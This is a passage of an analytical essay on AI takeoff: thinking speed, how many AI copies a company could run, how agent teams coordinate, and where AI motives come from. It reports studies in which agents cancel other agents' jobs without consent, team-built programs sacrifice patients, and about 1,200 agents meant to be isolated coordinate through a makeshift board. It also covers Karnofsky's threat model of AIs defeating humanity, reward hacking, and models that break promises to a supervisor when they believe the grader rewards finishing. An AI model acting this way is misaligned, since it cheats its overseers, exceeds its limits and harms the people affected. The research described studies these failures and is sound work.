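Halving every term gives T/2 = 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which is the same series without its first term. So T − T/2 = 2, which means T = 4. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, almost all of them at the very end. The speed ratio reaches about 1,000 when a day and a half remains, and about a million when two minutes remain.

Physics rules out an infinite speed explosion. Chalmers noted that relativity and quantum mechanics limit how fast anything can compute, and that a finite supply of energy would do so even without them. But he thought human brains were unlikely to be anywhere near those limits. The fastest nerve signals travel at roughly 100 metres a second, about three million times slower than light. A speed explosion would therefore have to end, but by then AIs could be thinking too fast for people to cope with.

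A more immediate problem is that someone has to make the chips. By the twenty-first doubling, the series leaves one minute to design, manufacture and install a new computer. Suppose instead that half a year of every two-year cycle is factory time, which faster thinking doesn't shorten. Each doubling then takes at least half a year. Ten doublings, which make computers about a thousand times faster, would take eight years instead of four. That is still much quicker than the 20 years they would take without any speed-up, but the pace would level off at about two doublings a year.

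Solomonoff's own model, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), describes a population explosion, which adds researchers without speeding up any of them. He assumed that the cost of computing was halving every four years, and that the rate of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Cheap computing would pay for artificial scientists, who would make computing cheaper still. Once there were as many artificial scientists as human ones, the cost would halve every two years. At the rate of spending he thought reasonable, his equations reached infinity after about 11 years. He took this to mean that the equations would break down before then, and predicted at least hundredfold growth over the period.

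### How fast current models think

Developers usually measure a model's speed in tokens per second. A token is a word or part of one, and averages about three quarters of an English word. In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, a comparison of several hundred models, listed GPT-6 Astra at 67 tokens per second, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 89 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 94. The fastest model listed was Celeris-1, at 1,581. OpenAI reports speeds of up to 750 for Ultrafast. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so Astra writes about 20 times as fast as a person talks, and Ultrafast at its top speed writes more than 200 times as fast.

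These figures are a poor guide to speed of thought, because models differ in how much text they need to reach an answer. Most leading models write out long chains of reasoning before they reply. In late November, Artificial Analysis recorded a wait of more than three minutes before Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, began its answer. Solar Pro 4, a model from the Korean company Upstage, writes at almost exactly the same speed as Gemini 4 Carbon, but it took 63.5 minutes per test task to Gemini's 32.8 and scored 14 on the site's intelligence index to Gemini's 60. Even within one company, a model that writes faster can take longer to finish a task. Claude Sonnet 5.5 produces about 50% more tokens per second than Opus 5.5, but took 31 minutes per task to Opus's 25.

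A better measure is how long a person and an AI each take to finish the same task. By that measure, AIs are sometimes slower than people. *ComponentBench* (2026) found that on small tasks involving a single part of a web page, even the quickest agent took 3.7 times as long as a human, a speed ratio of about 0.27. In *ClawBench* (2026), which tested everyday online tasks, the median time was 266 seconds for people and 593 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, a ratio of about 0.45. Both tests used models that companies have since replaced, and speeds are improving.

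The ratio rises above 1 on longer work. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) collects office and professional computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes per task in its simulations and scores 72.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol needs about 75 minutes and scores 65.7%. The speed ratios are therefore roughly 2.4 for Astra and 1.3 for Sol, although neither model completes every task. If Sol spent all 75 minutes generating text, Ultrafast could raise its ratio to about 18. The real gain would be smaller because web pages and programs would load no faster.

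Much of AI agents' speed advantage comes from taking fewer steps. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with human workers on tasks that both completed. The agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast, but they also took 96.4% fewer actions. On those averages, each action took an agent about three times as long as it took a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likewise reports that agents are several times faster than humans on software tasks they complete, largely because they can often write a program in one attempt and have less to look up. So part of the measured speed advantage comes from what the models know rather than how fast they run.

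*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of speed. It tested models on 50 games and web tasks in which the situation keeps changing, such as bidding in a live auction or steering a moving snake towards apples. In one version the world paused while the model was thinking, and in the other it carried on. Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks when the world paused and 14% when it did not. A sufficiently fast Opus 5 could therefore complete five times as many of these tasks without being any more intelligent.

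In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average and agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. People succeeded 72% of the time, and the best agent 32%. The web tasks favoured the agents, because people needed time to understand unfamiliar rules that the models took in quickly. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on these tasks 52% of the time, and people 7%. Tang and colleagues also tested a model called Jev, which answers in under a second but succeeded on all three attempts at only 8% of the tasks. This result fits Vinge's example of a dog that thinks faster without becoming more intelligent.

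Measured speed ratios on whole tasks range from well below 1 to somewhat below 10. A ratio of 50 would be a large advance on these results, and none of them is close to a million.

### Hanson's objection from growth

A higher speed ratio would matter much less if faster thinking did not produce faster progress. The economist Robin Hanson made an early argument that it might not, during a September 1998 debate about Vinge's singularity on an email list for enthusiasts of future technology (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Hanson took Vinge to believe that progress speeds up with the processors that carry it out, and he offered two facts against this. Growth accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, while human brains stayed at the same speed. Computers then became enormously faster during the twentieth century, but growth barely changed.

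The first fact shows that progress can accelerate without faster thinkers, but faster thinkers could still accelerate it further. The second is a more direct challenge. Hal Finney, a programmer, replied that computers might have had too little power so far to make a difference. He thought it plausible that if machines had problem-solving methods as good as people's, and thousands or millions of times humanity's total power, the ability to solve problems would grow by a similar factor.

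Finney's condition about methods is the important part of his reply. For most of the twentieth century, computers did the arithmetic while people decided what to calculate and what the results meant. Faster processors therefore sped up a part of the work that was already quick. Agents now do some of the deciding, so twentieth-century growth is a poor guide to what faster processors will do.

Finney also suggested that ideas might come out of laboratories far faster than society could adopt them. He called the result "social shear", with some people racing ahead while others held back. Hanson answered that growth had long worked this way, because there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice. This is his better argument, because if the world is already short of the means to use ideas, a faster supply of them would do little for growth. He added that even if progress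 did follow total computing power, it would double about every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for what Vinge had in mind.

### Hall on science at higher speed

J. Storrs Hall, a researcher in nanotechnology and AI, thinks the only thing AIs will add to progress is speed. In Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5*, he points out that individual scientists have probably not become cleverer since Galileo's day, but the scientific community has become vastly more capable because each discovery or instrument improves the work of many other people. He expects self-improving AI to advance in the same way, but faster.

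Hall argues that anyone who disagrees must believe in a form of intelligence that people could write as a program but that no group of people could imitate, however fast they worked. He thinks no such intelligence can exist, because people can carry out by hand any computation a machine can. He concludes that AIs will never understand anything humans could not have understood "given enough centuries".

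Hall's argument moves too quickly from carrying out a computation to understanding it. A room of clerks could work through a chess program by hand and play brilliant moves without any of them knowing why the moves were good. The time required also matters. A large language model performs something like a hundred billion arithmetic operations for each word, so a clerk who did one operation a second would need about 3,000 years to produce one word. The argument therefore doesn't rule out strong superhumanity in any sense that would matter to people living alongside it.

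Hall also claims that AIs would change only the dates on the curve of human knowledge, not its shape. That would be true if every part of research sped up equally. If only the thinking sped up, subjects that need little else would advance faster than the rest. Mathematics might advance by a century while medicine, where researchers have to wait for patients to get better or worse, advanced by a few years. People would then get discoveries in an order that human researchers alone would never have produced.

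### The steps that do not speed up

Experiments take as long as the things they measure, and factories and committees have their own pace too. The limit on the whole project is the same as in the automation of research. If thinking makes up a share p of a project's time and the speed ratio is s, the project goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

As s grows, this approaches 1/(1 − p) and never passes it.

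Take an invented example, a two-year project to develop a new battery. The team spends 50 weeks reading, designing and analysing results. Making samples takes 14 weeks, charging and discharging them until they wear out takes 30, and managers and safety officials need 10 weeks for their decisions. Now speed up only the team's thinking:

| | Human team | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 50 | Ratio of 1,000,000 |
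|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, design and analysis | 50 weeks | 5 weeks | 1 week | 30 seconds |
| Making samples | 14 weeks | 14 weeks | 14 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Testing samples | 30 weeks | 30 weeks | 30 weeks | 30 weeks |
| Human decisions | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Whole project | 104 weeks | 59 weeks | 55 weeks | 54 weeks |
| Overall speed-up | 1 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

A ratio of 10 delivers most of the possible gain. Going from 50 to Vinge's million saves one more week.

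When METR measures a new model, for example, it runs an agent about a thousand times on its test tasks. These runs should take about a day in total, but the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks because equipment fails, tasks need repair and several people check the results for cheating. If the agents finished instantly, METR would save about one day out of seven to fourteen.

The table is based on the overly pessimistic assumption that a team with far more time to think would run the same experiments as before. Finney expected machines to run simulations larger and more detailed than any human mind could manage, and a good simulation can replace some laboratory work. If better planning and simulation let the battery team skip half of its sample-making and testing, at a ratio of 50 the project would take 33 weeks and go about three times as fast. Some waiting would remain,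 because a simulation is only as accurate as the measurements behind it, and somebody still has to check that the finished battery lasts. The wait can shrink much further when the experiments run on computers. OpenAI reports that its researchers used to start a batch of experiments overnight and read the results in the morning, and that with Ultrafast they are beginning to fit several rounds into one working day.

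People also need time to understand what they are deciding about. Solomonoff listed the major inventions of the previous hundred years, including the aeroplane, nuclear weapons and the digital computer, and said that any one of them might take a person years to appreciate. He asked readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year. He hoped that intelligent machines would explain each new technology to people, and thought people would be foolish to use one that nobody could explain.

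Human decisions differ from the other slow steps because an organisation can choose to leave them out. A battery wears out at its own rate, but a company can let an AI approve the next stage. The temptation to do so is greatest in work that is nearly all thinking, such as writing software. Suppose a software project takes 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for people to approve things. If the thinking is done 50 times faster, it takes less than two days, and the approvals account for 85% of the remaining time.

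## What large numbers of AIs add

Faster thinking doesn't help a worker who is waiting for an approval, but a company with many workers can have the others do something else. AI workers are unusually easy to add. A human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, and the thousandth takes as long as the first. A trained model is a set of files, and any computer with enough memory can run another copy of it. Solomonoff wrote in 1985 that training a very intelligent machine would cost a great deal but training the next one would cost very little, because its owners could transfer the contents of the first machine's memory to the second.

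The number of AIs can also jump suddenly. A large language model processes trillions of tokens in training, while a day of research work takes roughly half a million. A company that had just trained the first AI able to do a researcher's job would therefore already have the hardware to run a vast number of copies.

### How many workers one company could run

To estimate the number, divide the computing power available by the power that one worker needs. Chan and colleagues measure both in tokens:

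1. OpenAI has enough hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day.
2. On a set of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. This stands in for one researcher's working day.
3. Ten trillion divided by 500,000 is 20 million.

By this estimate, OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while the leading companies each employ thousands. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

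The 20 million figure measures work done per day, and far fewer copies would be running at any moment. At GPT-6 Astra's 67 tokens a second, a copy running nonstop would write 5.8 million tokens a day, nearly as much as 12 researchers. About 1.7 million such copies would do the work of all 20 million. The estimate already includes the AIs' speed, so multiplying it by a speed ratio would count the speed twice.

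The figure assumes that the company would take all of these chips away from its customers, and that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than a current model. Both assumptions push the figure up. The calculation also leaves open whether the AIs could do the job. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), whose method Chan and colleagues follow, arrived at tens of millions of workers, but only for a narrow set of tasks.

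Holden Karnofsky's older and larger estimate, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, counts arithmetic operations instead of tokens. He assumed that a human-level AI would take 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, or it could run about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compared that number of copies to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. If the training took only three months, the same chips could run about 1.2 billion copies at once.

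Karnofsky's figure of 300 million is 15 times the central estimate from Chan and colleagues, and somewhat above the top of their range. Much of the gap is because he was imagining the hardware of about 2036. The newer estimate is the better guide because it starts from an existing company's hardware and from work that models have already done. But both estimates support Karnofsky's main point, that AIs no smarter than people could be numerous enough to matter.

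### Solomonoff's population explosion

Copying a model onto existing chips produces one large jump in the number of AIs. For the number to keep rising, their owners need more chips or ways to run each copy with less computing power. Solomonoff modelled this later stage.

He imagined that engineers would build 10,000 duplicates of the first human-level machine, enough to match the world's computer scientists. Let c be the size of the research community, human and artificial, with a starting value of 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on artificial researchers. His equations are

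dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

where A is a constant. The first equation means that the community grows as fast as its budget can buy hardware. The second means that the rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers. Combining the two gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, a community twice as big grows four times as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's series. Spending has surprisingly little effect on how soon the community becomes infinite. If R is 1, enough to match the whole human community within a year at the starting price, it takes 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, which is Solomonoff's figure, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5.

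The second equation is the weak one because it ignores that ideas get harder to find. In the 1998 debate with Finney and colleagues, Hanson pointed out that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how quickly computers improved. He also doubted that doubling the number of computer researchers would halve the time needed to double a computer's performance. Hanson was answering Yudkowsky, but his point is a stronger objection to Solomonoff's model, which gets all its acceleration from the number of researchers.

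A population explosion could happen without Solomonoff's acceleration, though. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If prices kept falling at those rates, the number of AI workers that a fixed budget could run would grow a hundredfold in between eight months and about two years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Some of the past fall in price came from better chips, so the same growth would take longer with software improvements alone. But it could happen even if r, the returns to research effort, stayed below 1 for a while.

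### A country of geniuses

The best-known picture of such a population comes from *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He asks what a national security adviser should fear if a "country of geniuses" appeared in about 2027, with 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. They would think ten times as fast as everyone else.

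Amodei defines powerful AI as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. The hardware that trained it could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with extra training for particular jobs. In a later essay, from 2026, Amodei still expects this. He thinks it likely if AI's abilities keep growing with computing power for just another year or two, as they have for a decade.

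Amodei's numbers are plausible. Millions of copies at that speed would do the work of tens or hundreds of millions of people, which overlaps with the range from Chan and colleagues. But the minds in his country are also better and faster than human ones, so his picture can't show what numbers alone would add. A country also has a government, laws and a division of labour, while copies in a data centre have only the organisation that somebody gives them or that they can work out for themselves.

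### When numbers become aggregate intelligence

Twenty million workers who all do the same thing achieve no more than one worker would. In the growth model, duplicated effort lowers λ, the exponent on the number of researchers. Suppose a company goes from 2,000 human researchers to the equivalent of 20 million, a 10,000-fold increase. If λ is 1, research goes 10,000 times faster. If λ is 0.5, it goes 100 times faster, and if λ is 0.25, only ten times. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel, which this model leaves out.

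Duplicated effort matters less when workers are searching for an answer they can check. If one attempt at a proof has a one in a thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63% with a thousand independent attempts and 99% with 5,000. These odds hold only if the attempts are independent. If the model has a blind spot that hides the proof, every copy has it too, and more attempts won't help.

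Shared errors do even more harm when nobody can check the answer. Suppose 101 advisers vote on a question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they are copies that all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time, and the other hundred advisers add apparent agreement but no accuracy.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives an example of copies making the same choice. Groups of nine agents had up to eight jobs to complete, and did best when their members did not all pick the same resource. In some groups, each agent's instructions included a different number, while in others all nine agents saw the same one. With OpenAI's Sol model, groups completed an average of 7.25 jobs with different numbers and 5.12 with a shared number.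 With Google's Gemini, the averages were 7.25 and 5.50. Overall, agents chose the main resource almost equally often in both conditions, so the different numbers helped by spreading the choices more evenly within each group. They did not help with Anthropic's Haiku, which chose the same resource every time whatever number it saw.

Copies of an AI can share what they learn much more easily than people can. A developer who improves a model can install the new version everywhere at once, whereas a surgeon has to teach each pupil separately. Solomonoff went further in an afterthought to his 1985 paper, arguing that two experts in the same head are better than two in the same room, because people can share only what they can put into words. The parts of one large machine would have full access to each other's workings, so he expected a machine with n times the capacity to be much more than n times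 as productive.

Current agents still work together like two experts in the same room. They typically work separately and exchange messages and files, so each agent has access only to the reasoning that the others write down. They can read and write very quickly, but Solomonoff's larger gain would require a different design.

### Teams that do worse than one agent

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each agent served a different person with a single coordinator that served everyone. In one of their four settings, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs, so somebody had to decide which jobs mattered most. The table shows how much of the best possible value each arrangement achieved:

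| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Team that can exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| Team that cannot | 7% | 2% |

Larger teams did not use their extra members. As team size rose from 4 to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5. GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or cut back other agents' jobs without consent several times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

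More communication did not always help. In a second setting, agents had to find urgent appointments for patients at a fully booked clinic. Opus 5 agents that could not message one another succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with 69.5% for those that could. The agents without messaging still had shared patient notes, which apparently gave them enough information.

These failures were fairly easy to fix. In the budget-sharing setting, Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead told to maximise total value, and teams of four and eight then beat the coordinator. At the clinic, three extra instructions, such as booking the appointment before ending the call, raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the ordinary coordinator. So the agents already had most of the ability they needed but lacked a good way of working together.

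The agents in these tests served people with competing interests, which would cause trouble in a human team too. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) instead gave every agent the same goals. A manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model, had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A single agent did the same job for comparison. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because treating 27 of the 28 sepsis patients among the 100 in the test would push the average cost to $1,445, even if nobody else were treated. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

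Teams sacrificed patients more often than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the test, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for those of single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but at most about 5 for the two weaker models. On a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer who has tested a model on its own therefore can't assume that a team of copies will behave the same way.

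Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Team members were less likely to test the finished program, so they discovered fewer of its failures, and they were less likely to fix those they did discover. Controlling statistically for these three behaviours reduced the average gap from 24 points to 4. The explanation worked less well for the news task. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change any part of it.

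The sepsis teams had nine members and the largest clinic teams about fifty, far fewer than an AI civilisation would have. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models. But there is no obvious reason why the same problems would disappear by themselves in a larger group, and in the budget-sharing tests they got worse as groups grew.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is the best evidence that very large teams of AIs can succeed. According to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company divided its agents into groups and gave them different versions of the problem. Some tried to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth, while others tried to prove that it can break down. The group that found the answer had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached it 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra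 then took 17 hours to turn the proof into a form that a computer could check.

The work on this problem took about 130 billion tokens. If 500,000 tokens equal a day of research, that is 260,000 days, or about a thousand researchers working for a year. If OpenAI's total output is 10 trillion tokens a day, it is also about 19 minutes of that output. The internal model that did the work probably costs more to run than an average one, so the work took a larger share of OpenAI's resources than its token count implies, but the company could probably still run many such efforts at once.

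The agents sent 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote. This suggests that they worked separately for long stretches and exchanged messages occasionally. A group of 10,000 has about 50 million pairs, so if each message went to one agent, the great majority of pairs never communicated directly.

People did much of the organising. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents. The staff encouraged different groups to try different approaches, which reduces duplicated effort. After about 100 agents had solved a related problem, the Euler equations for fluids without friction, the staff moved agents from other problems and gave them that solution. The staff later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

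It is hard to tell how much the number of agents contributed. OpenAI did not report how far a hundred agents would have got on Navier–Stokes, and it switched to a better version of the model partway through. Mathematics also suits large teams unusually well, because a computer can easily check a finished proof and discard thousands of failed attempts. The sepsis teams had no such way to check whether they had balanced lives and money correctly.

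### Whether firms and markets got there first

Organised groups have for centuries done things that no one person could do. In the 1998 debate with Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan used this fact to argue that the singularity had already happened or was under way. He had heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. Companies can make such things because language, writing, money and law let large numbers of people cooperate for long periods. Sullivan described Western markets as an ocean of minds that forms huge structures when they are needed, such as the one that sent people to the Moon, and dissolves them afterwards. A chief executive makes decisions based on more work by others than any one person could do.

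Sullivan thought that linking minds directly would transform life for individuals but change little at larger scales. Groups of linked minds might be more efficient, with lower training costs and less self-interest among their members, but they would work like a modern economy. He also saw no reason to expect them to be perfectly rational, since even a single human brain is error-prone and inconsistent. He granted that people dissolving into a shared pool of thinking abilities would count as a "singularity" if the word just means the point past which a novelist can't imagine stories, even if national income rose only modestly.

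In the same debate, Vinge said he had come to find a related scenario, "Metaman", much more plausible. In it, humanity and its technology grow together into a kind of superorganism. He expected this to be a very gentle takeoff, and recalled an audience member at a 1982 conference saying it had happened centuries ago.

Sullivan is right that aggregate intelligence can exceed any individual's, and his argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks superhuman achievements must be incomprehensible or disastrous. But a firm is superhuman at only some kinds of thinking. It can design an airliner, but it often can't find a better mathematical idea or write a better novel than its most talented employee could alone.

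His claim that little would change above the human level is harder to accept, because human members keep firms within familiar limits. A firm can grow only as fast as it can hire, and its competitors hire from the same population. It makes decisions in meetings, slowly enough for governments and customers to keep up. Its employees have lives outside it, so they can refuse an order, warn the public or leave. They also have different educations and experiences, so they tend to make different mistakes. A firm made of AI copies could double its staff as soon as it had the chips, and work through the night at several times human speed. A bad idea that persuaded one copy might persuade them all. Sullivan counted the AIs' reduced self-interest as an efficiency, but it would also remove one of the usual reasons employees resist their employers.

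### One body, rival groups or neither

Karnofsky's argument that AIs could defeat humanity depends on the AIs working together, which he explicitly assumes. On that assumption, he argues that spreading the AIs among many companies and governments would not help, because only the total number of AIs would matter. If the AIs did not work together, 300 million of them might spend most of their effort competing on behalf of their owners.

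The same training doesn't give copies of a model the same goals in practice. In Paliskara and colleagues' tests, copies of one model worked for different users and competed for the same budget. This suggests that AIs would tend to divide according to the people and companies they worked for. AIs from different companies would also have trouble trusting each other. An AI invited to join a conspiracy would have to work out whether the invitation came from another AI or a human investigator. Any reliable way for AIs to prove their intentions to each other would probably also help people inspect them.

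But such divisions can break down. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation began coordinating through a makeshift message board. Copies can also act alike without communicating. If millions of copies have the same flaw and meet the same situation, they may all make the same bad choice within hours. An outsider might mistake this for a plan. The shared flaw would also defeat a safeguard that relied on one copy to catch another's mistakes.

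There may not be a definite number of minds. Vinge observed in 1998 that the parts of a distributed computer system constantly start, stop and change. He thought that if some of those parts had at least human-level ability, this would do "weird things" to the idea of a lasting self. OpenAI's agents already worked a little like this, since within a single week people could reassign groups of them, move the groups to a newer model and give them one another's results.

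A group of AIs can be reorganised much faster than a human institution. A company might need years to replace a culture in which everyone leaves problems to somebody else. By adding three instructions, Paliskara and colleagues turned a clinic team that did worse than a single agent into one that did better. Today's disorganised teams are therefore weak evidence about how well the same models could work together next month.

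## Whether AI motives would differ from ours

Faster and more numerous AIs could do more of whatever they are trying to do, so their effect on people depends on their goals. Writers on the singularity often describe future machines as "alien", which can mean several things. An AI might have goals that people do not share, or think in ways that people find hard to follow. It might also live under different conditions, since its owners could copy it, pause it, merge it with another mind or delete it.

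Any of these differences can occur without the others. A chess program and its human opponent both aim to win but choose their moves in very different ways. Two opposing generals may think alike but want opposite things. An exact software copy of a human brain would start out with human goals and a human way of thinking, but its life would be unlike any human's if its owner ran a thousand copies every morning and deleted all but one every evening.

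AIs with different goals from ours are the most direct threat to people. Unfamiliar thinking and living conditions matter mainly because the thinking could hide a harmful goal and the conditions could change what an AI has reason to want.

### What Vinge argued

Vinge wrote most about the conditions in which AIs would live, because he expected superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves. In his 1993 paper, he argued that ideas of good and evil would not fit a world of minds without fixed boundaries, because those ideas assume separate, unchanging minds that exchange information slowly. He expected the result to be deeply strange even if people managed the transition as kindly and cleverly as they could.

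None of this implies that AIs would be hostile. Vinge came closest to connecting how a mind lives with what it wants when he imagined the best outcome, in which people become the superhuman minds and live indefinitely. Such a mind would have to keep growing to avoid repeating itself, and he asked, without answering, what fellow-feeling it could have for the person it had been. Outgrowing something is not in itself a reason to stop caring about it, since most parents have outgrown childhood and still care about their children.

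Vinge said less about how AIs would think. He guessed that some human-equivalent machines, built into larger systems for narrow jobs such as signal processing, would be more like whales than humans.

Vinge suggested that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than ours because it could lack the human habit of treating competition as deadly. He thought much of that deadliness might be unnecessary in a world where losers can often copy the winners' methods and join their enterprises. But evolution also gave people sympathy, which a designed mind could lack too, so having no evolutionary past does not guarantee either benign or hostile motives.

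### Good's Meta-Golden Rule

Vinge saw a hint of how very unequal minds might treat each other in the "Meta-Golden Rule", which is to treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. He attributed the rule to Good from memory. He recalled hearing of it in the 1960s but could not find where Good had proposed it, and he asked readers for help in his notes.

The ordinary golden rule works partly because the other person can return the favour, which an inferior often can't do. A purely selfish mind would have reason to follow the Meta-Golden Rule only if a still more powerful mind might judge it by how it had treated those below it. AIs could be in that position, since each generation might soon be weaker than the next and would benefit from a custom of kindness to predecessors. But the newest generation would have to keep up the custom, and its predecessors would have nothing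 to offer in return.

Vinge added that if people could follow the rule, that would be some evidence of how plausible such kindness is in the universe. Humanity's treatment of animals is mixed evidence at best. The rule may describe how a decent AI would behave, but it gives an AI little reason to care about people if it doesn't already.

### Whether intelligence brings good goals with it

A sufficiently intelligent machine might work out for itself that it ought to be kind. The usual objection is that intelligence helps a mind achieve its goals but doesn't determine what those goals are. A con artist, for example, may understand a victim's wishes better than the victim's friends do, and use that understanding to steal.

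The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in a 1998 comment on Vinge's singularity. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. He thought it a mistake to expect such a mind to rebel and adopt a worthier purpose, because that tendency would at most be a fact about human psychology. The mind would also have a reason to keep its purpose, since it would judge any proposed change of goal by how many benches would result, and it would make fewer if it stopped wanting them.

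A philosopher who believes in objective moral truths could reply that a superintelligence would discover them. That reply also assumes that anyone who grasps a moral truth will act on it. If a mind can know that something is wrong and do it anyway, as people seem able to, better moral knowledge does not guarantee better behaviour. Bostrom's argument is also limited, because it shows that intelligence could go with almost any goal, but not how likely each combination is.

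Bostrom argued that people should be able to influence the values of the first superintelligences, because people will create them or might become them. He concluded that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless somebody made a serious mistake. He thought the bench-maker was possible, but found it hard to imagine why anybody would choose to build one. If he is right, Vinge's comparison with rabbits fails.

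### How a model gets its motives

Bostrom's reply is most convincing if makers choose an AI's goals as directly as they choose its hardware. Developers of current models cannot choose goals that directly. They first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, mostly written by people. They then train it on examples of good answers, and on tasks where a person, another model or a program scores its attempts.

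Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* describes training in which a program checks a model's answers. The model tries the same task hundreds of times, and training reinforces every step of each attempt that reaches the right answer. Because the program checks only the final answer, the model gets the same reward for cheating as for doing the work. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking.

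Even without cheating, a model can learn the wrong lesson. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a game-playing agent earned rewards for collecting a coin. The agent learned to run to the right, where the coin had always been, instead of looking for it.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, uses "motive" to mean a pattern of thinking that favours whichever actions an AI model expects to bring about some result. The result could be high reward, or something as small as a closing bracket after every opening one. The definition is a way to predict the model's decisions, and it doesn't imply that the model has feelings or a long-term plan.

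On this definition, several motives can lead to the same good behaviour. A model might write working code because the user wants it or because the grader will score it highly. It might also want a high score only to stop its developers from changing it in ways that would interfere with some other aim. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers intended, all of these motives earn the same reward, so the developers cannot choose between them through training, and the wrong one can take hold even when training is routine.

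### Models that side with their grader

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, designed a way to tell some of these motives apart. If a model is working for its grader, changing its beliefs about what the grader wants should change its behaviour. The researchers trained models on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents describing a world in which the grader preferred one thing and some other authority preferred the opposite. They didn't put the grader's wishes in the instructions because a capable model might recognise that as a test.

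They trained two copies of each model, with the preferences swapped. In early trials they had described only one authority's wishes, and models tended to assume that everyone else agreed. Putting two authorities in conflict removed that ambiguity.

The first tests used harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The conflicting authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional European Union laws. The tests covered four snapshots from one training run of OpenAI's o3, in a version without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader more strongly against every other authority. Preferences changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the models had not just become more responsive to invented documents in general.

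The next test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other version reversed them. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

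| | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late snapshot | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

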